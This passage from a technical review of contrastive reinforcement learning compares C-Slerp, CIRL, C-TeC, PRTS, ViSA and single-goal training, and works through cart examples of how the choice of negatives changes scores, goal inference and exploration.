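Park and colleagues tested C-Slerp on six block-building tasks and six locomotion tasks, using five random seeds. They provided no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals to start with. The block tasks come from BuilderBench, a simulated benchmark in which every cube must end up within 1 cm of its target height.

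C-Slerp learned to stack eight cubes, a task on which established exploration methods never succeeded in a billion steps. In this version, however, the agent selects a cube and applies forces directly to it, without a gripper. With a simulated gripper, which has to grasp and release each cube, the tallest tower had five cubes. C-Slerp was the only method that succeeded on all the gripper tasks, and most of the five baselines succeeded on none. On a tower of two cubes, ordinary contrastive RL did about as well as C-Slerp. C-Slerp's advantage also grew with distance in the locomotion tasks.

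The two methods differ in more than their waypoints. The contrastive RL baseline used a Euclidean distance as its score, and in the block tasks C-Slerp also drew extra negatives from the same trajectory. C-Slerp with K fixed at 0 is a cleaner comparison because it keeps the codes and the loss but always pursues the final goal. It made little progress on the eight-cube tower. Versions with a fixed, larger number of waypoints did hardly any better there, and all of them ended below the adaptive version in a large ant maze.

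For the tower, always following the first or second waypoint worked better than following later ones, while later ones worked better in the maze. The adaptive rule beat every fixed choice in both, but its threshold still needed tuning, since 0.4 was best for the tower and 0.2 or 0.3 was better in the maze.

Without the rotation, the agent learned nothing in the tasks tested. Park and colleagues attribute this failure to the symmetry of the plain inner product. Removing the rotation also makes ℓ_K the same for every K, so the program picks the number of waypoints at random. With a random rotation that stayed fixed during training, the agent learned, but unstably.

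As an agent approaches its goal, the chosen number of waypoints generally falls, which suggests that the codes capture the remaining time. One exception was the humanoid in a U-shaped maze. After reaching the goal, it fell over and could not get up, and the number of waypoints rose again because its body was no longer at the target height. The success rate in these tasks counts any run in which the body came within half a metre of the goal, even if it did not stay there.

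## Goal inference and exploration: what the negatives decide

When an agent compares actions for a single goal, as in the earlier examples, the goal's frequency among the negatives cancels. But each goal's score includes a subtracted term, the log of that goal's frequency, so comparisons between different goals depend on where the negatives come from.

In the original cart example, with γ = 0.9, walk scores higher for position 0 than for position 1, although the cart spends far more of its future at position 1. If the negatives cover the three positions evenly, the order reverses:

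| After walking | Position 0 | Position 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Score with the usual negatives | 0.693 | 0.577 |
| Score with evenly spread negatives | −0.562 | 0.888 |

The scores measure different things under the two sets of negatives. With evenly spread negatives, the score equals the log occupancy plus a constant, so the scores rank goals by how much time the cart will spend there. With the usual negatives, the density ratio is also the probability that the cart walked, given that it is at the goal, divided by the overall probability of walking, which is 50%. A cart at position 0 must have walked, so the ratio there is 2 and its log is 0.693. A cart at position 1 walked with probability 0.81/0.91, or 89%, so the ratio there is 1.78. Position 0 is therefore stronger evidence that the cart walked, even though a walking cart spends more time at position 1.

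### Inferring a goal from an action

This second question matters to an observer who sees the cart walk and wants to know its goal. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each goal is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that an agent with that goal walks. If the agent chooses actions in proportion to their Q-values, it walks with probability 1 when its goal is position 0, 0.89 when it is position 1, and 0 when it is position 2.

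These probabilities are exactly half of exp f for walk, because exp f* = Q/p(g) and p(g) is the average of the two actions' Q-values. Dividing by p(g) corrects for how easy the goal is to reach. If both actions lead to a goal equally often, we can't infer from the agent's choice between them whether it wants that goal.

The observer still needs a prior. If all three goals are equally likely in advance, walking makes position 0 the more likely goal, 53% to 47%. If the observer uses the frequencies among the negatives as the prior, p(g) cancels and the answer is the occupancy again, 19% to 81%. This prior is reasonable only if agents want states as often as they pass through them. A maze corridor may be very common among the negatives but rarely be a goal.

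### CIRL: inferring a goal from a demonstration

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) extend this reasoning to whole demonstrations in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*. Their method, contrastive inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), first trains an agent without rewards or demonstrations. The agent then sees one demonstration, infers the goal and pursues it without further training.

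CIRL assumes that the probability of a demonstration rises exponentially with its total reward. For a demonstration τ, the posterior is

p(g | τ) ∝ p(g) · exp[Σ r_g(s, a) − log Z_g]

Here p(g) is the prior, and r_g is the familiar reward of 1−γ times the probability of being at g next. The partition function Z_g adds up the exponential of the total reward over all possible trajectories, so it is large for goals that agents often reach by accident. It corrects for easy goals, as the frequency among the negatives does in the density ratio. (One displayed equation in the paper sets f itself equal to Q/p(g), but the exponential belongs there.)

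Without this correction, an imitator can infer the wrong goal. Wantlin and colleagues prove this for the forward-backward (FB) representation, an earlier method that learns policies for many reward functions at once. When FB imitates a demonstration, it effectively rewards each state in proportion to how much the demonstrator visited it.

The counterexample has two states. In the first, the agent can stay or try to leave, and an attempt to leave succeeds half the time. The second state has no exit. The demonstrator always tries to leave, but with γ = 0.5 and the current step counted, the first state still has an occupancy of 0.67 and the second 0.33. FB therefore gives the first state the higher reward, and its policy stays there.

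The density ratio identifies the right goal. If staying and trying to leave are equally common anchors, the first state makes up 0.83 of the negatives and the second 0.17. After an attempt to leave, the ratio is 0.8 for the first state and 2 for the second. The second state is the right goal because an agent that wanted the first would have stayed.

In this example, FB fails only when γ is below 2/3. At γ = 0.99, the same failure requires an exit that works less than about 1% of the time. The proof shows that FB can infer the wrong goal when the demonstrator's goal is difficult, but not that this happens often.

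### Where CIRL's prior comes from

Z_g is hard to compute, so CIRL learns the posterior from sampled trajectories. In the theory, the program draws a goal from p(g), the policy pursues it, and a separate network learns to predict the goal from the resulting trajectory. The training examples account for Z_g automatically, because the policy also passes through the easy states when it pursues other goals.

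The practice goals therefore determine the prior over goals. CIRL picks them with GoalKDE, which fits a smooth density to the states visited so far and gives the agent the stored state with the lowest density as its next goal. This encourages exploration, but it also gives unusual states a high prior probability of being goals. The consistency proof assumes that demonstrators' goals follow the same prior as the practice goals, which may not be true when a person chooses the goals.

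The printed pseudocode also departs from the theory. It trains the goal network on the same batch as the score, where the goals are later states from the trajectory rather than commanded goals. If the actual code does this too, the network learns where agents go, which can differ from the goals they were pursuing.

The program combines evidence by predicting a Gaussian distribution over goals from each state-action pair and multiplying these distributions. The exact posterior has a similar form, because the exponential of a sum of rewards is a product. But if each factor is a complete posterior, the product includes the prior once per step, so a long demonstration exaggerates any bias in the practice goals.

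### How well CIRL imitates

Wantlin and colleagues tested CIRL in simulation on a two-joint arm, an arm that pushes an object, and the ant. They trained an expert for each task with contrastive RL, recorded it pursuing 2,000 goals, and measured what share of the expert's reward each imitator earned. CIRL beat FB, another general-purpose method called HILP, and a baseline that copies the expert's action from the most similar state in the demonstration. It even beat a version of FB trained on the expert's own data.

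Better goal inference explains only part of this lead. When both methods used the demonstration's last state as the goal, CIRL was still far ahead of FB. FB did better when given the goal CIRL had inferred, but it still trailed CIRL. CIRL's policy is evidently better at reaching goals, perhaps because it trains only to reach goals, while FB has to train for every reward function.

The last state was also a good guess at the goal in these tasks, since the expert could reach its goal and stay there. A better test of inference used experts that earned ordinary rewards for running forward, jumping or flipping. CIRL again came closer to the expert's reward than FB and HILP did, but only after the researchers had extended the ant's goals to include its height and velocity. CIRL therefore inferred the values of variables that the researchers had chosen. They report training each type of policy with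 a single random seed, so small differences in any of these results are weak evidence.

### Using the score to reward exploration

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, use the score to make an agent explore without any goal. Their method, C-TeC, draws a recorded future state for each state-action pair and pays the agent the negative of the score. The average reward covers many future states for one action, so the frequencies among the negatives do not cancel. With an optimal score, the average is

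−Σ μ(g | s, a) · log [μ(g | s, a) / p(g)] = H(s, a) + Σ μ(g | s, a) · log p(g)

The left-hand side is the negative Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. On the right, the entropy H, which Mohamed and colleagues call surprise, measures how unpredictable the future is. They call the last term familiarity because it is higher when the future consists of states that are common in the data.

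For the cart, the values are:

| | Surprise | Familiarity | Reward | Reward with evenly spread negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0.325 | −0.797 | −0.472 | −0.774 |
| Walk | 0.486 | −1.085 | −0.599 | −0.612 |

Walking has the less predictable future, but sprinting earns more because walking's future includes time at position 0, which is rare in the data. If the negatives are spread evenly, all positions are equally familiar and walking earns more. Changing the negatives therefore changes which action the agent prefers, even though the cart stays the same.

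The reward is at most zero, which it reaches when an action's future looks just like the data as a whole. It is therefore higher for actions that can lead to many familiar places. In a small example by Mohamed and colleagues, an agent chooses between a branch where it moves on at every step and one where it gets stuck 90% of the time. With C-TeC, the agent takes the first branch, because the resulting future matches the data better. With ETD, a related method that rewards being many steps away from earlier states, it takes the second.

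### Why a reward for familiar futures leads to exploration

An agent that never moved would also earn the maximum reward, because its future and its data would both consist of the same state. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge such solutions but report that they do not occur in practice. They argue that random early behaviour, data collected by a mixture of old policies, and newly discovered states keep the agent moving.

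The reward they use also differs from the ideal one. Its score is a negative distance between codes, so the reward is the distance itself, which splits into two parts:

distance = InfoNCE loss − log Σ exp(−distance to each candidate)

The loss is high when the network predicts the future badly. The sum roughly estimates the density of the current state, so subtracting its logarithm gives the agent a bonus for being in a state it has rarely visited. With an exact log density ratio, that logarithm would be nearly constant and the bonus would disappear. The robot experiments penalize InfoNCE's free term, which should weaken the bonus, but the experiments in a survival game do not.

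One experiment suggests that these departures from the ideal matter. Replacing the two encoders with a single network that takes the state, action and future state together made exploration much worse. A single network can represent a wider range of ratios than a distance between codes can, so if the formula fully explained the exploration, the single network should have done at least as well.

### What C-TeC discovered

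The main tests counted how many different positions an agent visited in an ant maze and a humanoid maze, and how many positions a robot arm moved a cube to. C-TeC reached more positions in all three tests than a random policy and three established exploration methods, with five seeds per method. It had visited about 1,900 positions in the ant maze and 140 in the humanoid maze after 50 million steps, and about 2,500 and 230 after 500 million. Only C-TeC's humanoid learned to jump over the maze wall.

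C-TeC and ETD did about equally well in the ant maze. C-TeC did better with the humanoid and clearly better in Crafter, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft, while ETD did better with the arm. The researchers tried several settings for C-TeC but ran ETD with its published settings, which may have favoured C-TeC.

C-TeC also handled the "noisy TV", a standard trap for curious agents. The TV shows random colours, and many exploration methods draw the agent to it because it is unpredictable. Fresh noise at every step does not help a network match an action to its future, so the codes can leave it out. In a grid of 256 by 256 cells with a noisy region, C-TeC still visited every cell.

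### PRTS: progress towards a written instruction

*PRTS* uses written instructions as goals, so its negatives, about 2,000 per batch, are state-action pairs from demonstrations of other tasks. The positives for an instruction such as "put the spoon on the towel" are all the pairs in the batch from demonstrations of that task.

The paper's theorem equates the optimal score with the log of the discounted probability of completing the instruction, plus a constant for each instruction. This is simplest when every state-action pair belongs to only one task. But many tasks may begin with the same movement, and the network that encodes states and actions cannot see the instruction. The optimal score for the backward loss then follows in three steps:

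1. For an instruction l, a matching pair has a target proportional to γ^(T−t), where T−t is again the number of steps left in the demonstration, and a pair from another task has a target of zero.
2. If the same pair appears in several tasks, the network has to give it one score, so it learns the average target.
3. Only a share P(l | s, a) of the pair's appearances belong to l, so the average is proportional to P(l | s, a) · γ^(T−t).

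Taking logarithms gives

f(s, a, l) = (T−t) · log γ + log P(l | s, a) + d(l)

where d(l) is a constant for the instruction. The score therefore measures both progress and how clearly the robot's behaviour points to this task. At the γ of 0.995 used in training, a movement that four tasks share equally loses log 4, or 1.39, which is as much as 277 extra steps would cost. A low score may mean that the robot has far to go, or only that its movement would suit several instructions.

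The score also leaves out the risk of failure. The targets assume that every demonstration succeeds, so a delicate grasp and a safe one have the same value if both come 50 steps before the end. Learning the difference would require recordings of failures.

### What the PRTS tests show

The full system starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Training on 167 billion tokens of robot demonstrations and visual questions took about a week on 64 H100 processors. The most informative test compares the full system with the same system trained without the contrastive losses. Both then learned from the same demonstrations in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, but neither was trained on the modified versions of these tasks.

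| Test | Success without contrastive losses | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Different starting pose for the robot | 56.1% | 72.4% |
| Sensor noise | 72.3% | 81.3% |
| Objects in swapped positions | 13.8% | 24.3% |
| New instruction in a familiar scene | 20.1% | 31.5% |
| Objects with a different look or size | 84.5% | 82.3% |

The contrastive losses made little difference on familiar tasks but helped a lot with some unfamiliar ones. Even so, the robot failed more than two-thirds of the time when following a new instruction. The comparison removes both directions of the loss at once, so the gain could come from telling tasks apart, tracking progress, or both.

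On a real two-armed robot, *PRTS* succeeded in 95.9% of attempts over 11 tasks, against 85.5% for π0.5, a leading model of the same kind. In an office task that takes about two minutes, the success rates were 95% and 40%. The models had the same final training but different initial training, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the contrastive losses.

None of these tests uses the score to choose actions, so the results are evidence that training on progress produces useful codes, but only indirect evidence that the score measures progress accurately.

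### Which goals the policy practises on

The policy network needs goals during its own training, and these need not come from the same source as the negatives. Eysenbach and colleagues pair each stored state with a random stored goal. They could instead pair it with a state that followed it in the recording, but such goals are usually close by, so the policy would mostly practise short trips that earlier policies had already made. Random goals include the far side of the maze, which is closer to what a person might ask for. But for some random pairs, no recorded route leads from the state to the goal, and the policy then learns from scores that are mostly error.

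The choice of practice goals matters because the policy network has limited capacity. It can't learn the best action for every pair of state and goal, so it does best on the pairs that appear most often in training. With unlimited capacity, the choice would not matter as long as the practice goals covered every pair.

The offline version does use goals from the recorded future, because its imitation term makes sense only if the goal is a state that followed the recorded action.

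The policy's objective can also make the policy depend on p(g). The 2022 objective, the average of f, avoids this, but CIRL maximises the average of exp f plus a small entropy bonus. Since exp f is Q/p(g), a goal half as common among the negatives gets twice the weight. This does not change the best action for any single goal if the entropy bonus is negligible, but a network with limited capacity will favour rare goals at the expense of common ones.

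### Negatives from the same trajectory

When recordings differ in ways unrelated to the agent's actions, a network trained with ordinary negatives can use those differences to match an anchor to its future. For example, if each recording has its own lighting, the network can match them by lighting alone. Negatives from the anchor's own trajectory remove this shortcut because they share its lighting.

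But their distribution depends on the anchor, so it no longer cancels when the agent compares actions. Let u(g | s, a) be the average share of the recorded future that is spent at g, with every step counted equally. If all the negatives come from this future, the optimal score under the binary loss is

f(s, a, g) = log [μ(g | s, a) / u(g | s, a)]

If each of the cart's recordings has 100 steps after the anchor, Sprint spends one of them at position 1, so its ratio there is 0.1/0.01 = 10. Walk spends 98 of them there, so its ratio is 0.81/0.98 = 0.83. The agent therefore sprints through its goal. The numerator gives more weight to early visits, while the denominator weights all visits equally, so the score measures how early the visits come, not how much time the cart spends at the goal.

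Mixing the two kinds of negatives is safer. If a share β of the negatives comes from the same trajectory, the denominator becomes (1−β) · p(g) + β · u(g | s, a). For the cart, walking keeps the higher score until β reaches about 0.78.

Mohamed and colleagues tried such a mixture by including several anchors from the same trajectory in each batch. C-TeC then explored more in the humanoid maze and the arm task. This doesn't show whether the mixture would harm goal reaching, because C-TeC never uses the score to choose between actions for a commanded goal.

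### Negatives from another data set

Negatives could also come from a separate collection of states. If q(g) is the frequency of a goal in that collection, the new score is

log [μ(g | s, a) / q(g)] = old score + log [p(g) / q(g)]

The added term depends only on the goal, so it affects only comparisons between goals. For the cart's position 0, switching to evenly spread negatives adds log(0.095/0.333) = −1.255, which turns 0.693 into −0.562, as in the first table. An engineer who knows both frequencies can make this correction after training.

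The new collection has to include every goal that matters. If a goal never appears in it, the optimal score is infinite for every action that can lead to that goal, so a trained network's ranking of those actions depends on its errors.

Visible differences between the two collections cause a similar problem. Suppose the positives show a white table and nearly all the negatives show a yellow one. The network can then separate them by colour, without learning which action leads where. Once it does, the updates become tiny, so it tends to learn little else. The optimal score still ranks the actions correctly, but training may stall long before the network learns that score.

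## Single-goal training: goals that were never reached

A goal that no recorded trajectory has reached appears in neither the positives nor the negatives. Its density ratio is 0/0, so the formula for the optimal score is undefined for that goal.

The loss does not constrain the score for a goal that was never reached. Suppose no recording includes position 3 on the cart's track, and sprint has the code (1, 0) and walk the code (0, 1). An agent sent to position 3 will sprint if that position has the code (2, 0) and walk if it has the code (0, 2). Both codes fit the recordings equally well.

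A trained network still outputs a score for position 3. That score is an extrapolation, because all goals pass through the same encoder and every update for a visited goal also shifts the scores of unvisited ones. In a continuous space, almost every exact goal is missing from the recordings, but the network has usually been trained on similar states. Extrapolation is hardest for a goal unlike anything recorded, such as a closed box when the lid was on the table in every recording.

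The policy-improvement lemma guarantees only that a new policy is not much worse than the old one, so if the old policy never reaches the goal, the new one may never reach it either.

### Commanding one hard goal

An agent can still learn to reach a goal it starts with no data about. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025) gave a contrastive agent the same difficult goal in every episode, without rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. They expected this to fail, partly because the value function "will predict bogus values" for the goal until the agent reaches it. Apart from the choice of commanded goal, the algorithm is the InfoNCE version of contrastive RL, including its penalty on the free offset.

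The experiments used three tasks for a simulated Sawyer robot arm and one maze task. An episode counted as a success if the agent came close enough to the goal at least once.

| Task | Goal | Successes of a random policy | Average trials before the agent's first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawyer Box | Lid on top of a box | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 3,197 |
| Sawyer Bin | Block in the other bin | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 9,329 |
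| Sawyer Peg | Peg inside a narrow hole | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 15,895 |
| Point Spiral | A set place in a spiral maze | 0 in 400,000 episodes | 11,724 |

The random policy's failures imply a success rate below about 1 in 200,000 on the arm tasks, so luck cannot explain the agent's first successes. Liu and colleagues plot success rates as curves without listing final values, but they report that the agent solved the arm tasks with all five seeds. On all four tasks, the single-goal agent did considerably better than one that collected data for easy, medium and hard goals that a person had chosen.

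Single-goal training did not help other algorithms. The researchers tried soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reward-based method, with sparse rewards, with hindsight relabelling, and with detailed rewards designed for each task. They also tried RIS, which uses subgoals halfway to the goal. These methods rarely reached the goal, except for RIS in the spiral maze.

Long before its first success, the contrastive agent learned to move its hand, then to nudge the object, then to pick it up. It also did things with no obvious use, such as punching the lid of the box until it flipped over. Once it could reach the goal reliably, it moved the object to fewer new positions.

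These results are stranger still because the policy network is trained on goals drawn from stored future states, so it isn't trained on the hard goal until a state close to that goal has been stored. Until then, the policy's response to the hard goal is an extrapolation, like the score. When Liu and colleagues trained the policy only on the hard goal, using the extrapolated score directly, performance got worse.

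### Goal-like states as a hidden reward

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, explain the exploration by how similar each state's code is to the goal's code. In their analysis all codes have length 1, and the similarity of a state x to the goal is ψ(x)ᵀψ(g). Their first theorem assumes that training makes the code of a state-action pair equal to the average code of the states that follow it:

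φ(s, a) = Σ μ(x | s, a) · ψ(x), summed over future states x

Taking the inner product of both sides with the goal's code gives

φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) = Σ μ(x | s, a) · ψ(x)ᵀψ(g)

The score is now the discounted average of future states' similarity to the goal. An agent that maximises it moves toward states that resemble the goal. This also works for a goal that was never visited, because the formula requires only that the goal has a representation.

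The assumption can hold exactly only if all the futures of an anchor share one code, since the average of different unit-length codes has length less than 1. Bastankhah and colleagues also derive a weaker version, in which the average only has to point in the same direction as φ(s, a). This is enough to rank the actions.

For the cart, suppose the similarity to position 3 is 0.2 at position 0, 0.3 at position 1 and 0.9 at position 2. Sprint then scores 0.1 · 0.3 + 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.84, and walk scores 0.19 · 0.2 + 0.81 · 0.3 = 0.28, so the agent sprints. If training on those sprints lowers position 2's similarity from 0.9 to 0, sprint's score drops to 0.03 and the agent switches to walking. It has then tried both actions without any information about how to reach position 3.

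### Why visited states stop resembling the goal

Untrained encoders give nearly the same code to every state, so at first every state's code is similar to the goal's. The second theorem describes how the codes of visited states become less similar to the goal's while the goal remains unreached. Each visited state's code is the sum of a shared part of length c, which points along the goal's code, and a remainder perpendicular to the goal's code.

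1. The shared part adds c² to the score of every pair, true or shuffled. InfoNCE depends only on differences between scores, so the shared part does nothing to reduce the loss.
2. Each update moves a code towards its true partner and away from the average of the candidates. The shared parts cancel, so the update changes only the remainder.
3. The update makes the remainder longer. Rescaling the code to length 1 then makes the shared part shorter.
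4. This continues until c is 0 and the visited codes are at right angles to the goal's.

With c = 0.9, a perfectly matched pair scores 1 and an unrelated pair scores 0.81, so the softmax can make the true partner only 1.21 times as likely as another candidate. With c = 0, the scores are 1 and 0, and the factor is 2.72. The training loss therefore falls when the representations omit what the visited states have in common, including their resemblance to the goal.

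The proof assumes a fixed code for the goal, large batches, long codes and small updates. It also depends on the rescaling in step 3, because the shared part would otherwise keep its length. Liu and colleagues did not rescale their codes, so the proof does not cover their experiments. Their penalty lowers the scores of visited pairs, which may have a similar effect.

After the first success, the goal becomes a positive example for the states on the successful path. Training then pulls their codes towards the goal's, and the resulting high similarity along the path guides the agent back to the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues observe this stage in their experiments but do not prove it.

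They compare the whole process to R-MAX, a classical exploration algorithm that assumes every untried state pays the maximum reward until experience corrects it.

### Isolating the cause

To find out whether neural networks are necessary, the researchers replaced them with a lookup table that stores a code of 16 numbers for each state. They also gave the agent the environment's rules so that it could compare the codes of possible next states. This agent still explored effectively in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three places. The states it visited most became the least similar to the goal before its first success, but the most similar afterwards.

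When the researchers replaced the codes with a table that stored a separate number for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal, and its success rate stayed low. Training never changes the table's entries for a goal the agent has not visited, so visited states keep their initial similarity to that goal. With codes, an update that separates two visited states also changes their similarity to every other state, including the unvisited goal.

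Bastankhah and colleagues attribute the exploration to low-rank codes, meaning codes with too few numbers to represent every possible table of similarities. Their codes are limited in this way, because they have 16 numbers and three disks have 27 legal arrangements. But the experiment compares using codes with using none and doesn't vary their length, so it is good evidence that shared codes matter and weaker evidence about their rank. In a related result with neural networks, Liu and colleagues found that exploration was worse when one network took the state, action and goal together than when two encoders produced separate codes.

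Other experiments test whether similarity drives behaviour. The researchers fixed the codes of a patch of a four-room maze to match the goal's code. The agent visited the patch far more often, and frequently detoured there even in episodes when it reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the negative of the goal's code, the agent avoided the room and found another route. They suggest that this method could keep an agent out of dangerous areas.

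### ViSA: goals that training rarely samples

ViSA, by Nakamura and colleagues, addresses a milder form of the problem. The policy can reach some goals that seldom come up as positives, because geometric delays favour states soon after the anchor. For each positive and each negative, ViSA draws an extra state from later in the same recording, with states near the end the most likely. The robot has already been in these extra states, so ViSA adds no data about goals the robot has never reached.

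Treating the extra states as ordinary positives would change the distribution of delays, and with it the occupancy that the score estimates. ViSA avoids this by using them to estimate mutual information. If x is the ordinary positive and y the extra state, the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(anchor; x) = I(anchor; x and y) − I(anchor; y | x)

The left-hand side is the usual objective. ViSA estimates the two terms on the right as follows:

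- **Joint information, J.** A lower bound estimates how much the anchor reveals about x and y together. Its score is the ordinary score for x plus a second inner product, for which another encoder takes both x and y.
- **Unique information, U.** This is what the anchor reveals about y once x is known. Estimating it directly would require many anchors with the same x, so the program uses the chain rule again and subtracts I(anchor; x) from the joint information. InfoNCE gives a lower bound on I(anchor; x), and a method called CLUB estimates an upper bound on the joint information.

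Training maximises J − U. The paper prints U with the opposite sign, which contradicts both the chain rule and its statement that training raises the lower bound and reduces the upper one. If the estimates were exact, the extra states would cancel and leave the original objective. Any benefit must therefore come from how the extra states shape the codes when data are limited.

In six simulated tasks, with three runs each, ViSA generally matched or beat earlier contrastive RL. The tasks included pushing a box, lifting one, and turning a valve with a three-fingered hand. The gains were clearer in harder versions, for example when the arm had to push the box along the shortest path.

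Further tests on a valve task support both the choice of extra states and the objective. Raising γ to 0.999 or 0.9999, a simpler way to sample distant states, made results more variable and slightly worse. Taking the extra states from unrelated recordings and training on J alone each did worse than the original method. On the real hand, ViSA turned the valve to the target angle in about 60% of attempts, roughly 1.5 times the rate of earlier contrastive RL. Both methods started this task with policies trained in simulation.

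### Useful exploration and correct scores

A correct score for an unvisited goal would rank actions by their true chance of leading there. Successful exploration is weak evidence that the scores are correct, because the lookup-table agent also explored well, even though nothing in its table links an unvisited goal's code to the goal's location.

A more extreme test replaced the goal's code with a random vector that did not represent any state in the maze. The lookup-table agent still went from room to room and eventually covered the whole maze. Once every state's similarity to that vector was about zero, the agent wandered at random.

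One experiment by Bastankhah and colleagues comes close to testing correctness directly. At several points in training, they moved the agent's starting position closer to the goal. The agent went to the nearest region whose codes resembled the goal's, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself, so the codes that had helped it explore were misdirecting it.

Neural networks may do better than a table because they can use regularities such as coordinates. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent an impossible goal in a maze, it seemed to head towards the goal and then got stuck, leaving a fair number of states unexplored. This suggests that the networks captured some information about the goal's direction but not about whether a route existed.

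Three tests would give clearer evidence:

- **Trial runs.** Before the first success, researchers could start the agent at many positions, including some near the goal, try different actions and count how often the current policy then reaches the goal. They would have to keep these runs out of training. A correct score would rank the actions in the same order as the counts.
- **Held-out regions.** They could remove every state in one region from the training data and compare the resulting scores for goals there with those of a network trained on the full data.
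- **Substitute goals.** They could compare how soon the agent finds the goal when it follows the real goal's code and when it follows a random one. If the real code gave no advantage, the agent would probably be exploring without information about the goal.

Existing comparisons with other exploration methods do not settle the matter. In a continuous four-room maze, single-goal contrastive RL succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 90% for PPO with random network distillation, a reward-based method with a bonus for unfamiliar states. When the researchers added an irrelevant third dimension to the maze, the contrastive agent visited 40% of the cells and the PPO agent visited 65%. Bastankhah and colleagues interpret the lower coverage as a sign that the contrastive agent concentrates on relevant states, but an agent that finds the goal early and keeps returning to it will also visit fewer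 cells.

Park and colleagues are unsure whether contrastive RL explores well enough for much longer tasks, even with larger networks.

### The loop between score and data

In single-goal training, the score influences where the agent goes, and the resulting recordings supply the positives and negatives for training the next score. This loop tends to correct scores that are too high. If a place's score is too high, the agent goes there, and training on the visit lowers the score.

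If an area's scores are too low, they can stay that way because the agent avoids the area and collects no data to correct them. Bastankhah and colleagues created this situation before training by making the representations of two small patches of the maze orthogonal to the goal's. The single-goal agent avoided the patches while other areas scored higher. If the goal had been inside one of them, the agent would have searched almost everywhere else first.

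Collecting more varied data removed one error but not another. An agent that pursued a new random goal in each episode did enter the patches, but the states it visited never fully lost their resemblance to the original goal, and it often got stuck in small areas where the resemblance was slightly higher.

A contrastive agent can also learn from another agent's recordings. In another experiment, the learner used only data from a second agent running alongside it. When the second agent also used single-goal contrastive RL, the learner learned to solve the task consistently. It was less reliable with data from R-MAX or from posterior sampling, which plans as if a randomly drawn guess about the environment were true. Since both are established exploration methods, the learner seems to need recordings of an agent that visits states in the order it would follow if guided by the learner's own kind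 of score.

After the first success, the loop favours whichever route the agent happened to find. In the bin task, one of Liu and colleagues' agents learned to push the block against the wall of its bin and flick it into the other bin, while another learned to lift the block and drop it gently. The two agents differed only in their random seeds.
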